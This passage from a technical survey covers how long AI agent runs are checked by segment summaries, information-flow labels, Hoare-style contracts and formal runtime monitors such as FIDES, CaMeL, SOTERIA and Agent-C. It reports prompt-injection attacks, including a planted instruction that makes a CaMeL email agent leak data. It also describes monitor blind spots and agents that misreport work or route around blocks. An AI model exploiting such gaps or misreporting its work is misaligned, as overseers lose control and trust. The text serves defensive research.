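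All possible histories can be sorted into groups, with two histories in the same group exactly when they are indistinguishable. According to the theorem, a finite automaton recognises the property if and only if there are finitely many groups, and the smallest such automaton has one state per group.

For any kind of checker, not just an automaton, the summary needs at least as many possible values as there are groups of indistinguishable histories. Suppose two distinguishable histories had the same summary. If both were followed by the continuation that distinguishes them, the next checker would receive the same summary and the same steps in each case, so it would give the same verdict, which would be wrong for one of them. One value per group is also enough, because two histories in the same group stay in the same group after any further step, so the group's name can serve as the summary.

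The rule about confidential files has three groups, which match the monitor's three states, so no scheme with only two possible summaries can work. If refunds are counted in whole dollars, the $500 refund limit has 502 groups, which fit in 9 bits. Ten unrelated rules with three states each have 59,049 combinations, which fit in 16 bits. These summaries are tiny compared with a typical segment, which has thousands of tokens.

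Parallel checking has to pass on somewhat more information, because a segment's summary must cover every possible history before it as well as every continuation after it. The rule about confidential files therefore has three possible handovers but five possible tables. An automaton with *n* states can have up to *n*<sup>*n*</sup> tables, although each has only *n* rows.

The theorem assumes that every continuation is possible. If the agent has no tool for sending anything outside, nobody has to keep track of confidential reads for this rule.

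### Totals, open tickets and deadlines

Each reviewer can report the total refunded in their own segment instead of listing 502 states, which is clumsy. The totals are $200 for steps 1–6 and $350 for steps 7–8, and their sum exceeds the agent's limit. The $350 total replaces the whole table because every row would contain the same instruction, "add $350".

Some rules have infinitely many groups but still need only a short summary. One example from the previous section is that, at every point, the agent must have received at least as many approvals as it has issued refunds. A surplus of five approvals and a surplus of six are distinguishable by six refunds, and the same goes for any two surpluses, so no finite automaton recognises the rule. But each segment can return two numbers:

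- *d*, the number of approvals minus the number of refunds in the segment
- *m*, the lowest value that this difference reaches within the segment, counting from 0 at its start.

Two neighbouring segments combine to

(*d*₁, *m*₁) followed by (*d*₂, *m*₂) = ( *d*₁ + *d*₂, min(*m*₁, *d*₁ + *m*₂) ),

and the run follows the rule if its *m* is not negative. Suppose a manager grants ten approvals in the first segment and the agent then issues three refunds, which gives (7, 0). In the second segment the agent issues five refunds, which gives (−5, −5). The second segment alone would raise a false alarm, but together they give (2, 0), so the run is fine. Bianculli, Ghezzi and Krstić (2014), in *Trace checking of Metric Temporal Logic with Aggregating Modalities using MapReduce*, built a parallel checker for timed rules that involve aggregates of this sort. It divides the work according to the structure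 of the formula.

To check that "every ticket that the agent opens, it eventually closes", each segment has to return data about individual tickets. A list of the tickets that the agent opened or closed in the segment, with the last action on each, is enough. When two segments are joined, the later entry for a ticket replaces the earlier one. If we cut the run after step 4, the first part returns "ticket 7: opened" and the second returns "ticket 7: closed", so no ticket is left open. With *k* tickets there are 2<sup>*k*</sup> possible sets of open tickets, so the summary may need *k* bits. Slicing by ticket would divide the check into *k* separate checks with one bit each.

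If there is a deadline, each entry also needs a time. Suppose tickets have to close within 50 steps of opening. The check of each segment then returns the step at which each ticket still open at the segment's end was opened, and the step at which each ticket already open at its start was first closed. A ticket that opens at step 480 and closes at step 520 passes, even if the trajectory is cut after step 500.

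Overlapping segments, as in the previous section, would make these timestamps unnecessary. Basin and colleagues calculate the extra processing this requires for the 24-hour limit on login sessions. Each one-day slice must also include the following 24 hours, so the monitors process every event twice. With week-long slices, they process only a seventh of the events twice, but fewer machines can share the work.

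### Labels that follow the data

The rule "nothing is sent outside after a confidential read" is easy to check, but it forbids harmless messages. An office assistant that has read one confidential file could never email a customer again. The company probably cares more about whether the message contains something from the file. Checking this requires tracking where each piece of data came from, which computer scientists call information-flow control.

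*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that labels every piece of data and gives anything made from several pieces a label that combines theirs. A confidentiality label can list the people allowed to read a document, and an integrity label shows whether the data comes from a trusted source. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one file and Ben, Carla and David may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a text based on both. Text based on a trusted and an untrusted source is untrusted. Before each tool call, a program compares the labels with a policy, such as a rule that an email may go out only if every recipient is allowed to read its contents.

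In a simple agent, the language model's whole conversation has one label. When the confidential file enters the conversation in step 2, the conversation and everything the model writes afterwards become confidential. The label then works exactly like the monitor's "read" state and blocks the same harmless messages.

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) avoids this by using two models. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, one model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a small Python program. The other has no tools and extracts information from the data. Each value in the program has a record of its sources and permitted readers, and a policy uses these records to allow or deny every tool call. FIDES (Costa et al.) hides data in variables only when reading it would change the conversation's label. The model can still open a variable, but the conversation then takes on that variable's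 label.

With separate labels, a segment's summary lists each value the segment leaves behind, along with the earlier values that went into that value and the labels the segment added to it. In the example run, steps 1–3 would return "the summary comes from the confidential file", and steps 7–8 might return "the report sent outside comes from the summary". Joining the two shows that the report comes from the confidential file. These lists compose as the tables do, but they grow with the number of values a later step could still use, including files on disk.

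Labels have worked well against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in data that the agent reads. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every such attack in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-like tasks. With the policies enforced, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o and 16% more when both used o1, though these models are now well behind the frontier.

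Reports differ on how much useful work this protection prevents. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says that CaMeL performs comparably to an unprotected agent, while Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, report that such systems lose up to 30% of completed tasks on AgentDojo. They also argue that the usual comparison is unfair because it treats the unprotected agent as if a person had approved all its risky actions. Their own agent, Prudentia, knows the policies and can ask a person to vouch for a document once instead of approving every action based on it, so a harmless email containing ten tasks requires one question instead of ten. Prudentia needed up to 1.9 times fewer human interventions than FIDES on AgentDojo, in runs without attacks and assuming that the person would approve each request.

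A label marking text as untrusted protects later agents only if the system passes the label on. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), several CaMeL agents work together, and the first two treat a planted instruction as untrusted data. That status doesn't limit what the third, an email agent, can do with the instruction. Its planning model reads the instruction directly, follows it and leaks private information.

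Information can also leak without any text being copied. Suppose the agent reads a confidential file and emails "Good morning" to an outside address only if the file mentions a merger. The greeting contains nothing from the file, but its arrival reveals the merger. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) notes that FIDES deliberately doesn't track secrets through such decisions. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested FIDES and its own tracker, NeuroTaint, on 40 such cases. NeuroTaint caught 37 and FIDES caught 17. In 140 cases where no data had propagated, FIDES raised 94 false alarms and NeuroTaint raised 1. In 14 harder cases, where several sources covered the same topic, NeuroTaint raised a false alarm every time and FIDES did so 9 times.

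False alarms build up because labels normally spread from all of a model's inputs to its output, even from inputs the model did not use. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) lists the safe removal of labels as an open problem. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates which inputs an output actually used from the model's attention (the internal weights that determine how much each word draws on earlier ones). When set to miss about 1% of real uses, the method removed 44% to 66% of the unnecessary links. That miss rate is for a single model call, and a long run may pass the same secret through many calls. If the misses were independent, a label would survive ten calls 90% of the time but a hundred calls only 37%.

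### When the summary grows as long as the history

Some rules need a summary that keeps growing. To check that an agent never makes exactly the same call twice, the check of each piece has to pass on a list of all the different calls so far. Replacing each call with a short fingerprint makes the entries smaller but doesn't reduce their number.

The summary has to hold even more if the user may ask the agent at any time to reverse all its changes, starting with the latest. The summary must then distinguish any two different sequences of changes, because the correct way to undo one would be wrong for the other. If there are *k* kinds of change, there are *k*<sup>*n*</sup> possible histories of *n* changes, so the summary has to list every change in order. It can still leave out irrelevant steps and long outputs, which may save a lot of reading, but it is practically a copy of the log if nearly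 every step is a change.

The same problem arises when checking that the final report describes the run accurately. The report might mention any detail, so no short summary of the earlier segments is enough to check every possible report. A checker can get around this by reading the report first and then asking the reviewers of those segments only about the claims in it. This catches false claims, but finding important omissions still requires someone to decide which events were important.

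### Summaries that a language model writes

In most of the examples above, the rule determines what to keep before anyone reads the run, and a program can compute the summary from labelled steps. A language model that writes a free-text summary, such as the memory that STITCH passes from one batch to the next, has to choose what to keep without knowing which later step will make it matter. After steps 1 to 6, it might write:

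> The assistant logged in, summarised the quarterly figures, and resolved ticket 7 with a $200 refund.

Everything in this summary is true, but it would also fit a run in which the quarterly figures were public. The right verdict on steps 7 and 8 differs between the two runs, so by the argument behind the Myhill–Nerode theorem, no reviewer who has only the summary and those steps can judge both correctly. Using a stronger model as the second reviewer wouldn't help, because the first reviewer left out the fact that determines the verdict.

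Asking for a longer summary makes such omissions less likely, but it's safer to give the model a form whose fields come from the rules. For the example run, the model would fill in which of the five descriptions fits the segment, how much the agent refunded, and what last happened to each ticket. The model can still fill in a field wrongly, for instance by not recognising that a file is confidential. But a program can reject forms with blank fields and recompute the refunds and ticket entries from the log.

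No such form exists for a question like "did the agent's strategy make sense?", because nobody can list all the relevant facts in advance. A free-text summary may be the only practical choice. Xu and colleagues calibrated their method on labelled examples, so they can state how often it misses a use of the data. To get a comparable figure for written summaries, someone would have to judge the same runs twice, once from the summaries and once from the full record, and count how often the verdicts differ.

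## Can contracts between segments make their checks independent?

With summaries, a reviewer who starts in the middle of a run either waits for the previous reviewer's result or works through every possible starting situation. A contract avoids both by fixing a condition for each cut before anyone reads the run. One reviewer checks that the condition holds at the end of the first segment, and the other assumes that it holds at the start of the second. They can work at the same time, and each returns only a pass or a fail.

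### Hoare's rule for joining two checks

The idea comes from a logic for proving programs correct, which Tony Hoare published in 1969. Its basic statement, {P} *u* {Q}, means that if P is true when *u* starts, Q is true when *u* ends. P is the precondition and Q is the postcondition. In Hoare's logic *u* is a program, but it can also be a recorded segment. The rule for sequential composition is:

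from {P} *u* {Q} and {Q} *v* {R}, infer {P} *uv* {R}.

If P is true at the start, the first check guarantees Q at the cut, and the second check guarantees R at the end. The condition that the first segment guarantees at the cut only has to imply the one that the second segment assumes.

Preconditions and postconditions describe single moments, but most rules concern everything that happens in between. For safety rules, a monitor's state can record whether a violation has occurred. No step leads out of the "violated" state, so a rule that is unbroken at the end of a segment was unbroken throughout it. The contract {P} *u* {Q} holds if every monitor state that satisfies P at the start of segment *u* leads to a state that satisfies Q at the end.

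### Where the proof breaks in the example run

Take the rule that nothing goes outside after a confidential read, cut the office assistant's run after step 6, and use "no confidential data is held" as the condition at the cut. The assistant holds no confidential data at the start. The two contracts are then:

- **Steps 1–6:** assume that no confidential data is held at the start, and guarantee that the rule is unbroken and no confidential data is held at the end.
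- **Steps 7–8:** assume that no confidential data is held at the start, and guarantee that the rule is unbroken at the end.

The second reviewer passes steps 7 and 8, because sending a report is harmless if the assumption is true. The first reviewer fails steps 1 to 6, because the assistant read the file in step 2 and still has its contents. The proof therefore fails at the cut between steps 6 and 7, and the failure appears in the first segment, before anything has leaked.

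This failure shows that the second reviewer passed steps 7 and 8 on a false assumption. It doesn't show that the run broke the rule, since the first check would also have failed if step 8 had been a private note. Someone has to check steps 7 and 8 again, starting from the real situation, and that check finds the violation in step 8.

A different condition at the cut moves the failure to the other reviewer:

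| Condition at the cut | Steps 1–6 | Steps 7–8 |
|---|---|---|
| No confidential data is held | fail | pass |
| Confidential data is held, and the rule is unbroken | pass | fail |
| The rule is unbroken, whatever data is held | pass | fail |

Every row contains a failure, because two passes would prove that the run followed the rule, and this run leaked. Reviewers who make no mistakes will therefore catch the leak whichever condition is chosen.

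The choice of condition affects false alarms. The first condition raises a false alarm when a run reads the file and sends nothing. The third raises one when a run never opens a confidential file and emails a customer a receipt in the second segment. Some condition fits every run that follows the rule, such as the monitor's exact state at the cut, but using a condition chosen this way would make the second reviewer wait for the first.

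A failed contract does not necessarily invalidate the checks of all later segments. Suppose a run has 20 segments and the agent holds confidential data at the end of segment 7 only. If the rule concerns data that the agent still has, and the agent erases every copy during segment 8, only segment 8 needs a second check. Under the stricter rule about reads, the condition stays false for the rest of the run.

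### Components that run side by side

Assume-guarantee reasoning uses contracts for components that run at the same time, such as two agents that share a folder. These contracts contain assumptions about what the components do to each other throughout the run, whereas a segment's precondition concerns only the moment the segment starts, after the previous one has ended.

This makes circular arguments possible. Suppose each of the two agents promises to keep confidential text out of the folder as long as the other does. The argument is sound if each agent complies at any step where the other has complied at all *earlier* steps. No steps come before the first, so both agents comply there, and therefore also at the second step, and so on. If each promise instead depends on what the other agent does at the *same* step, both agents can put confidential text in the folder at once without breaking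 their promises, because neither promise applies when the other agent fails to comply.

Promises that something will eventually happen are also risky. If one agent promises to approve a refund once it receives a request, and the other promises to send the request once it has the approval, both can wait forever without breaking their promises.

Checks on the segments of a single run are not circular if every assumption concerns earlier steps and someone checks the first assumption against the actual start of the run. They can become circular when a contract depends on what a later segment will do. One reviewer might pass steps 1 to 6 because the next segment is supposed to erase the file's contents before sending anything. The other might pass steps 7 and 8 because the previous segment was supposed to leave nothing confidential behind. Both segments would then pass even though the run leaks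 the report.

### Contracts on planned steps

*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies Hoare's idea to a workflow, the written instructions that divide an agent's task into steps. It gives each step preconditions and postconditions and uses Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, to test whether every step's preconditions follow from what earlier steps establish. In one faulty workflow, a step produced a list called "snippets", but the next step expected "passages" and a "summary". Lean reported the mismatch before any agent ran.

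The proof needs an assumption about the model, so Wang and colleagues add an axiom that whenever a step's preconditions hold, some possible outcome satisfies its postconditions. This is much weaker than Hoare's statement, which covers every outcome. A model that got the step right once in a thousand attempts would satisfy the axiom. A workflow that passes therefore has steps with compatible contracts, but its runs may still fail. A separate layer checks the postconditions on actual trajectories. In one coding run, it traced the failure to a step that had marked a fix as verified while tests were still failing.

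To see whether the proofs predict anything useful, Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 40 workflows for each kind of task. They picked three that passed and three that failed and ran them with five models. On 50 hard software problems, the passing workflows solved 58.3% on average and the failing ones 43.5%. On 100 questions about AI papers, the passing workflows scored 36.6% and the failing ones 27.5%. With only three workflows in each group, other differences between them might explain part of the gap.

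Repairing a failing software workflow gave more direct evidence. The workflow ran each step without the conversation from earlier steps, so the step that verified the fix lacked the evidence it needed. Restoring the conversation raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 52% to 62% and GLM-5's from 48% to 60%. Starting each segment with an empty conversation makes the condition "no confidential data is held" easier to guarantee, but it can also remove information that the agent needs.

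Checking only the conditions on single steps also missed many defects. Of the 40 workflows for questions about papers, 21 failed the full check, but only 8 failed when Wang and colleagues removed the requirements on the workflow as a whole. One such requirement was that the agent judge each answer option without letting earlier judgements influence it.

SOTERIA verifies a plan that the agent writes for the task at hand. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, represent a plan as a graph of states connected by tool calls, with conditions on the branches. Their system works out what is known at each state from the postconditions of earlier calls and the branches taken. It then uses Dafny, an automated program verifier, to prove for every call that

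what is known at the state, together with the branch condition, implies the tool's precondition.

SOTERIA also checks rules about the order of calls. For example, an airline agent may cancel a reservation only after confirming that none of its flights has departed. One plan looked up the reservation and confirmed that the booking was less than 24 hours old, but skipped the check for departed flights. The verifier rejects such a plan before the agent calls any tool. To check these rules, SOTERIA adds to the state a log of calls and a record of where each value came from, because the tools' own contracts don't contain this history.

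Plans can also contain sub-plans, such as one for cancelling a reservation and another for refunding it. SOTERIA verifies each sub-plan separately, then uses only the sub-plans' contracts when it checks the larger plan. In an experiment with GPT-5.4-mini on airline tasks, 65 of 68 plans passed verification when the agent could use ready-made sub-plans, compared with 38 of 60 when it had to write everything in one piece. Nearly half passed on the first attempt with sub-plans, compared with under a quarter without them. Composing contracts made verification easier here, though part of the benefit may come from the agent having less to write.

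An agent may not follow a verified plan. In He and colleagues' tests on the 50 airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini committed 13 violations with unverified plans, 10 with verified plans and 12 with added sub-plans. Gemini 3 Flash committed 27, 24 and 22, respectively. Violations dropped to zero for both models only when a monitor checked every proposed call and blocked those that broke a rule. The monitor also stops the run if a tool's result breaks that tool's postcondition, because the proof relied on it.

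With the monitor, SOTERIA had no violations on 207 tasks with four models, while the best other method followed the rules in 93% of tasks. This result is almost automatic, because He and colleagues score the runs against the same rules that the monitor enforces. The success rates are more informative. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88% of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56% under the best alternative, and 90.4% of the retail tasks, compared with 46.5%. On 43 longer tasks with files and documents, its rate was only 18.6%, compared with 11.6%.

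### Contracts on the calls an agent makes

ContrAgent, the system in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, checks contracts against the agent's actual tool calls. Each contract consists of two LTLf formulas, an assumption about the agent's environment and a guarantee about the agent. For example, if a policy service supplies valid authorisations, the agent must keep its refunds within the authorised limits. During a run, the contract has one of three values:

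- **Idle:** no continuation can satisfy the assumption, so the agent no longer owes the guarantee.
- **Fail:** the assumption can still hold, but no continuation can satisfy the guarantee.
- **Active:** neither failure is final.

If the agent must confirm every refund, the contract stays active after a refund because the confirmation may still come. If the session ends without it, the contract's value becomes "fail".

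"Active" doesn't show whether a confirmation is outstanding, but ContrAgent also stores the contract's formula, rewritten after each call to express what the rest of the run must still satisfy. After an unconfirmed refund, the formula requires that a confirmation eventually follow and that every later refund get one too. A checker could split the run there and give this formula to the next reviewer. ContrAgent doesn't do this because its contracts cover whole sessions, and it leaves the composition of contracts across agents to future work.

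They tested it with Gemini 2.5 Flash on 40 customer-service tasks in each of seven domains. Success means completing a task that the policy permits, and safety means not completing one that it forbids.

| Method | Success | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| No policy given | 91% | 32% |
| Policy in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second model judging each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker model, safety fell to 45% when the policy was only in the prompt but stayed at 98% with ContrAgent. ContrAgent's success rate fell to 68%, so the contracts stopped forbidden actions but couldn't make the agent more capable.

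A strict contract can largely determine the results. In recorded customer-service runs across three domains, Claude 3.7 completed 0% of tasks in all four attempts without breaking a rule. Most of its violations were of a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the share of tasks rose to 59%, 26% and 19% in the three domains.

*CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) addresses what happens between security controls. In one example, a gateway approves a payment to "merchant 9", then the next component looks up the account number and substitutes an attacker's. A signature on the final payment proves who produced it, but not that the account belongs to the approved merchant.

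In CONTINUITY, each control has a contract that lists the guarantees it needs from earlier controls, the guarantees it provides, the fields it must leave unchanged and the changes it may make. A control provides its guarantees only after its own checks pass. For a change of account, a trusted directory must sign a statement linking the merchant to the account number, and a separate program checks the signed statement. The scheme is close to Hoare's rule, but it also prevents a faulty control from simply declaring that its postcondition holds.

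Zheng and Yang prove that, under seven conditions, every protected outside action has a valid chain of authorisation, even if an attacker controls the model. One condition is a trusted starting point. Without it, showing that the agent's authority never increased would prove nothing, because the attacker could have chosen how much authority the agent had at the start. Another condition is that every route to the outside goes through the final check.

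Zheng and Yang's prototype allowed no harmful action in 2,560 simulated attacks and completed all 700 harmless tasks. The strongest combination that left out some of the controls let 65.6% of the attacks through. But Zheng and Yang, who run the security company ZAST.AI, designed the 32 types of fault themselves and ran no language model. The results show that the prototype enforces its contracts on these faults, but not how often it would stop real attacks.

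### Who writes the contracts, and what they take on trust

The four systems rely on different assumptions:

| System | Contract authors | What the proof or check covers | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean4Agent | A language model | The workflow's steps fit together | The model can complete each step |
| SOTERIA | A language model, then human reviewers | Every path through a fully verified plan follows the rules | The tools behave as their contracts describe |
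| ContrAgent | A language model or a person, then human reviewers | The recorded or proposed calls satisfy the formulas | The log reports events faithfully |
| CONTINUITY | The system's developers | Every protected outside action has a valid authorisation | The trusted keys, validators and final checks are sound |

A proof can be wrong if the contracts it starts from are wrong. Wang and colleagues checked 1,460 conditions that a model had written for 12 workflows and found 36 errors, mostly conditions that were too permissive. Correcting them changed no verdict. Preparing the rules took He and colleagues a few hours per benchmark, and they corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. Models have done much worse on other translation tasks. *TOWARD SAFE LLM AGENTS* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark on which models translated descriptions into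 a formal planning language with the right meaning 24.8% to 34.2% of the time.

### From single steps to whole runs

Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies of specification, verification and enforcement for language-model agents. They found that run-time monitors provide guarantees only for single steps or short stretches, and they rank safety over whole plans among the most important open problems. In one study they describe, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but agents found other unsafe routes and in most settings completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for seven of the field's nine main claims as very uncertain, so these figures may change considerably.

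One possible approach is to verify the most critical segments of a long run and join them with contracts. SOTERIA's sub-plans come closest to testing this, but they are parts of a plan that the agent has not yet carried out. No experiment on the four systems splits recorded runs into segments, checks each segment against a contract, and compares the combined verdict with a check of the whole run.

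Such an experiment would need to measure how often acceptable runs fail the conditions at the cuts between segments, and how often reviewers pass a segment that breaks its contract. It wouldn't need to test Hoare's rule, which is already proven.

### Contracts in working code

A postcondition on a model's output holds reliably only if something outside the model enforces it. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined how often programs enforce such conditions at 496 places where 40 popular open-source agent systems call a language model. For each place, one AI agent worked out, without seeing the code, which constraints the program needed. A second agent extracted the constraints the code contained, and a third compared the two lists. Human reviewers checked every stage.

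At 82% of the call sites, the program checked something both before and after the call. Even so, 63% of the expected constraints were unmet, and only 5.3% of the call sites satisfied their whole contract. The percentages depend on how demanding the expected contracts were, but the gap is large enough that stricter or looser contracts probably wouldn't change the overall result. Codewhale, a coding agent, runs a model's reply as Python if it contains a certain kind of code block. It checks that the reply contains code, but not that anyone approved running it.

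Weng and colleagues distinguish three strengths of constraint. The program can ask the model to comply, check the result in code, or make violations impossible. Of the constraints placed in prompts, 67% were only requests. A contract between segments that relies on such a request can fail whenever the model makes a mistake or follows an instruction planted in its data. An agent that has no way to send anything outside during a segment can't leak anything during that segment.

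Weng and colleagues identified 60 ways the missing constraints might lead to harm and triggered 38 of them in running systems. Enforcing the expected constraint in code stopped all 38.

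## How well do formal trace checks work on tool-using agents?

A correct formal monitor applies its rules to a log without mistakes, so experiments with one mainly test whether the rules fit the agent's tasks, whether the log contains what the rules refer to, and whether blocking a call disrupts the agent's work. Three studies have run such experiments on logs of tool calls. Elkoussy and Perez use their rule language, AgentLTL, to score finished runs or block calls during a run. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* replays recorded runs from public benchmarks through MonPoly, an existing monitor. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which allows a tool call only if the agent could still satisfy the rules afterwards.

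| | AgentLTL | Replay study | Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Seven models, from 26 billion to 1 trillion parameters | Mainly GPT-4o | Three Qwen3 models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 |
| Tasks | 12 procedures at five levels of difficulty | 6,803 office-like runs, 483 multi-step attacks | 165 customer-service tasks, 34 adversarial ones |
| Rules | Six types, generated for each task | Five general rules and nine specific ones | The written policies of a shop and an airline |
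| Time of the check | After the run or before each call | After the run | Before each call |
| Effect on task success | Measured | Not measured | Measured |

### Right answers from runs that break the rules

Elkoussy and Perez apply three rules to the two runs from the first section, in which an agent gives the same answer about some code but looks at the files in only one run. The agent must search before it answers, it must read a file, and everything the answer names must appear in some tool result. The run where the agent looked at the files satisfies all three rules, and the other run breaks all three.

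To measure how common such differences are, they wrote tasks in which the agent has to follow a set procedure, such as calling one tool on the even items of a list, another on the odd items, and a third on all the results. The tools do simple arithmetic and have names like "tool_a", so general knowledge doesn't help. A program carries out each procedure correctly and derives the rules from that reference run. The rules concern the choice of branch, the arguments given in the prompt, the overall order of calls, the order of particular pairs, the number of calls, and the exact arguments. A run's compliance score is

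1 − (total weight of the violated rules) / (total weight of all the rules).

DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94.4% of runs but passed only 15.3% of the checks on overall order, which was the weakest area for all seven models. Qwen3-Next-80B had a higher compliance score than DeepSeek-V4-Pro (0.874 compared with 0.735) but gave the right answer only 43.3% of the time.

These figures are not detection rates, because nobody independently labelled the runs as acceptable or unacceptable. A run that reached the right answer in a different but sensible order would also lose points. Elkoussy and Perez note that models sometimes batch calls that the procedure puts in sequence, which matters only for some tasks.

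They also asked three models where particular functions and classes were defined in 16 public code repositories, which gave 1,917 usable runs. With the default prompt, the two larger models were right about half the time, but in none of those runs did everything named in the answer appear in a file the agent had read. The test is strict, since a path the agent saw only in a directory listing doesn't count. Still, correct answers were much rarer for less popular repositories (24%, compared with 52% for the most popular), which suggests that the models were partly answering from memory. More runs passed when the prompt told the models to state only what they had read, but mostly because of refusals, which pass automatically since they name nothing.

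### Alarms on harmless runs

The replay study tests whether a few general rules can detect attacks. Its runs come from AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark, and STAC, a collection of attacks that spread the harm over several calls. The rules are written in metric first-order temporal logic, which extends temporal logic with time limits and variables for data such as a payee. Each of the five general rules requires approval before one kind of risky action: destroying data, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, or operating a device or changing its settings.

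On GPT-4o's AgentDojo runs, at least one rule fired in 70.1% of the successful attacks, but also in 29.3% of the harmless runs (36 of 123). On STAC, the rules caught the harmful last step in 347 of 483 attacks, or 71.8%. STAC contains no harmless runs, so it can't be used to measure a false-alarm rate. Three other monitors, one of them with a machine-checked algorithm, flagged the same number of attacks as MonPoly, so a bug in MonPoly probably didn't cause the errors.

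Formal trace checks can fail when the log lacks the events their rules look for. AgentDojo's runs contain no approvals, so a rule that requires one fires on every risky action, and a list of forbidden keywords would have given the same verdicts. The rules flagged 97.4% of the successful attacks on banking tasks, but also 79.2% of the harmless banking runs, because moving money is part of the job. This is partly because AgentDojo's user sends one message at the start and never gets a chance to approve anything. In τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations in which the agent has to ask before changing anything, 52.5% of the 1,980 recorded runs contain explicit permission before a change.

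A more specific rule, which fires only when the agent sends money to a payee who hasn't appeared in the earlier account data, did better. Compared with the general rule about money, it cut false alarms on GPT-4o's banking runs from 44% to 24%, but detection also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. The false-alarm rates are rough because they come from only 25 harmless runs. Across 700 harmless banking runs by many models, the specific rule removed 75 false alarms. It couldn't have added any, because it fires only where the general rule does.

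The general rules fired before the final harmful call in 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, with a median lead of one call. That would be early enough to stop the harm, but an innocent earlier action may have triggered some of these alarms.

Other harms don't show up in the order of calls. R-Judge, a third collection, consists largely of cases such as bad advice or disclosure of private information, where the problem is in the text. The rules flagged 23.6% of its unsafe records and 16.3% of its safe ones, a difference too small to be of much use.

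### Allowing only calls that leave a way to comply

Agent-C checks tool calls during the run against rules such as "before the agent reads an order's details, it must have identified the user who owns the order". When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trajectory so far and translates the trajectory and the rules into first-order logic. The Z3 solver then looks for a complete run that begins with this trajectory and satisfies the rules. If there is one, the call goes ahead. Otherwise the model has to produce a different call.

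In Agent-C, Kamath and colleagues call a trajectory compliant if at least one continuation satisfies the rules. This definition is close to the three-valued logic LTL₃, except that Agent-C considers only finite continuations. Both can therefore detect conflicting obligations that the weak view does not detect.

The proof that Agent-C works is an induction over the prefixes of the run:

1. The empty trajectory is compliant. If it weren't, the rules would contradict each other and no run could satisfy them.
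2. Suppose the trajectory so far is compliant and the model proposes a call. Agent-C executes the call only if the solver finds that the longer trajectory is compliant too.
3. The tool returns a result, which Agent-C adds to the last step. The paper argues that the trajectory stays compliant because a rule can refer only to the results of earlier calls.
4. Before the run ends normally, the solver checks that the trajectory satisfies the rules with no further calls.

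The argument about results seems to have a gap. Suppose there are three rules: every refund call must be followed by a receipt, a receipt may go out only after a refund call that returned "OK", and the agent may call the refund tool only once. The solver allows the refund call because it might return "OK". If the call returns an error instead, no continuation satisfies all three rules, even though Agent-C approved every call.

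The gap doesn't affect the main guarantee, which is that every run that ends normally satisfies the rules. The final check covers the complete trajectory with all its results. If the complete run satisfies the rules, every prefix was also compliant, because the rest of the run is a suitable continuation. But the agent can get stuck, and then the run can only end in an error state.

A run can also end in this state because the agent stops without doing something the rules require. Agent-C can withhold a compliant verdict from such a run, but it can't make the agent close the ticket. The guarantee doesn't cover what the agent writes to the user, or whether the formal rules match the written policy. It also depends on functions that must correctly report the state of the shop's or airline's database, and on no other program changing that state in the meantime.

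Agent-C gives the solver the whole trajectory each time, though the solver reuses some of its previous work. For many rules, the check would need only an automaton's current state.

Agentproof (March 2026) checks the graph of an agent's workflow before any run. This kind of check can cover paths that no recorded run has taken, but finding out which path an agent took still requires checking the log.

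### What blocking does to the agent's work

Kamath and colleagues count a task as successful only if the agent completes it and follows the policy throughout. All runs with Agent-C followed the policy, but as with SOTERIA, the scoring uses the same rules that the monitor enforces. The table therefore compares success rates:

| Model and domain | Followed the policy without Agent-C | Success without Agent-C | Success with Agent-C |
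|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, shop | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

Blocking didn't reduce the success rate of any of these models, and it roughly doubled the weakest model's. A run that completed its task but broke a rule counted as a failure, so some of the improvement may come from agents doing the same tasks in a permitted way rather than completing more tasks.

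For the adversarial tasks, the researchers listed the harmful call sequences by hand, which makes the test somewhat less circular. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful sequence in 29.4% of the shop tasks and 11.8% of the airline tasks. With Agent-C, no model did so in any task. Each domain had only 17 of these tasks.

Agent-C's checks made ordinary tasks with Qwen3-32B take 44% longer on average, 480 seconds instead of 333. Memory use rose by only about 3%.

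Elkoussy and Perez got much worse results from blocking. In their milder setting, a monitor blocks a call that breaks a rule and warns the model, but lets the call through if the model immediately repeats it. Compliance improved for five of the seven models. Average accuracy rose by 1.9 percentage points, but only because two models improved a lot, one of them from 50.8% to 91.1%. Accuracy fell for the other five models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which dropped from 94.4% to 71.1%. Elkoussy and Perez write in their discussion that this setting helps most models on both measures, but their table contradicts this for accuracy. In the stricter setting, where the monitor ends the run after three violations of the same rule, accuracy fell for all seven models.

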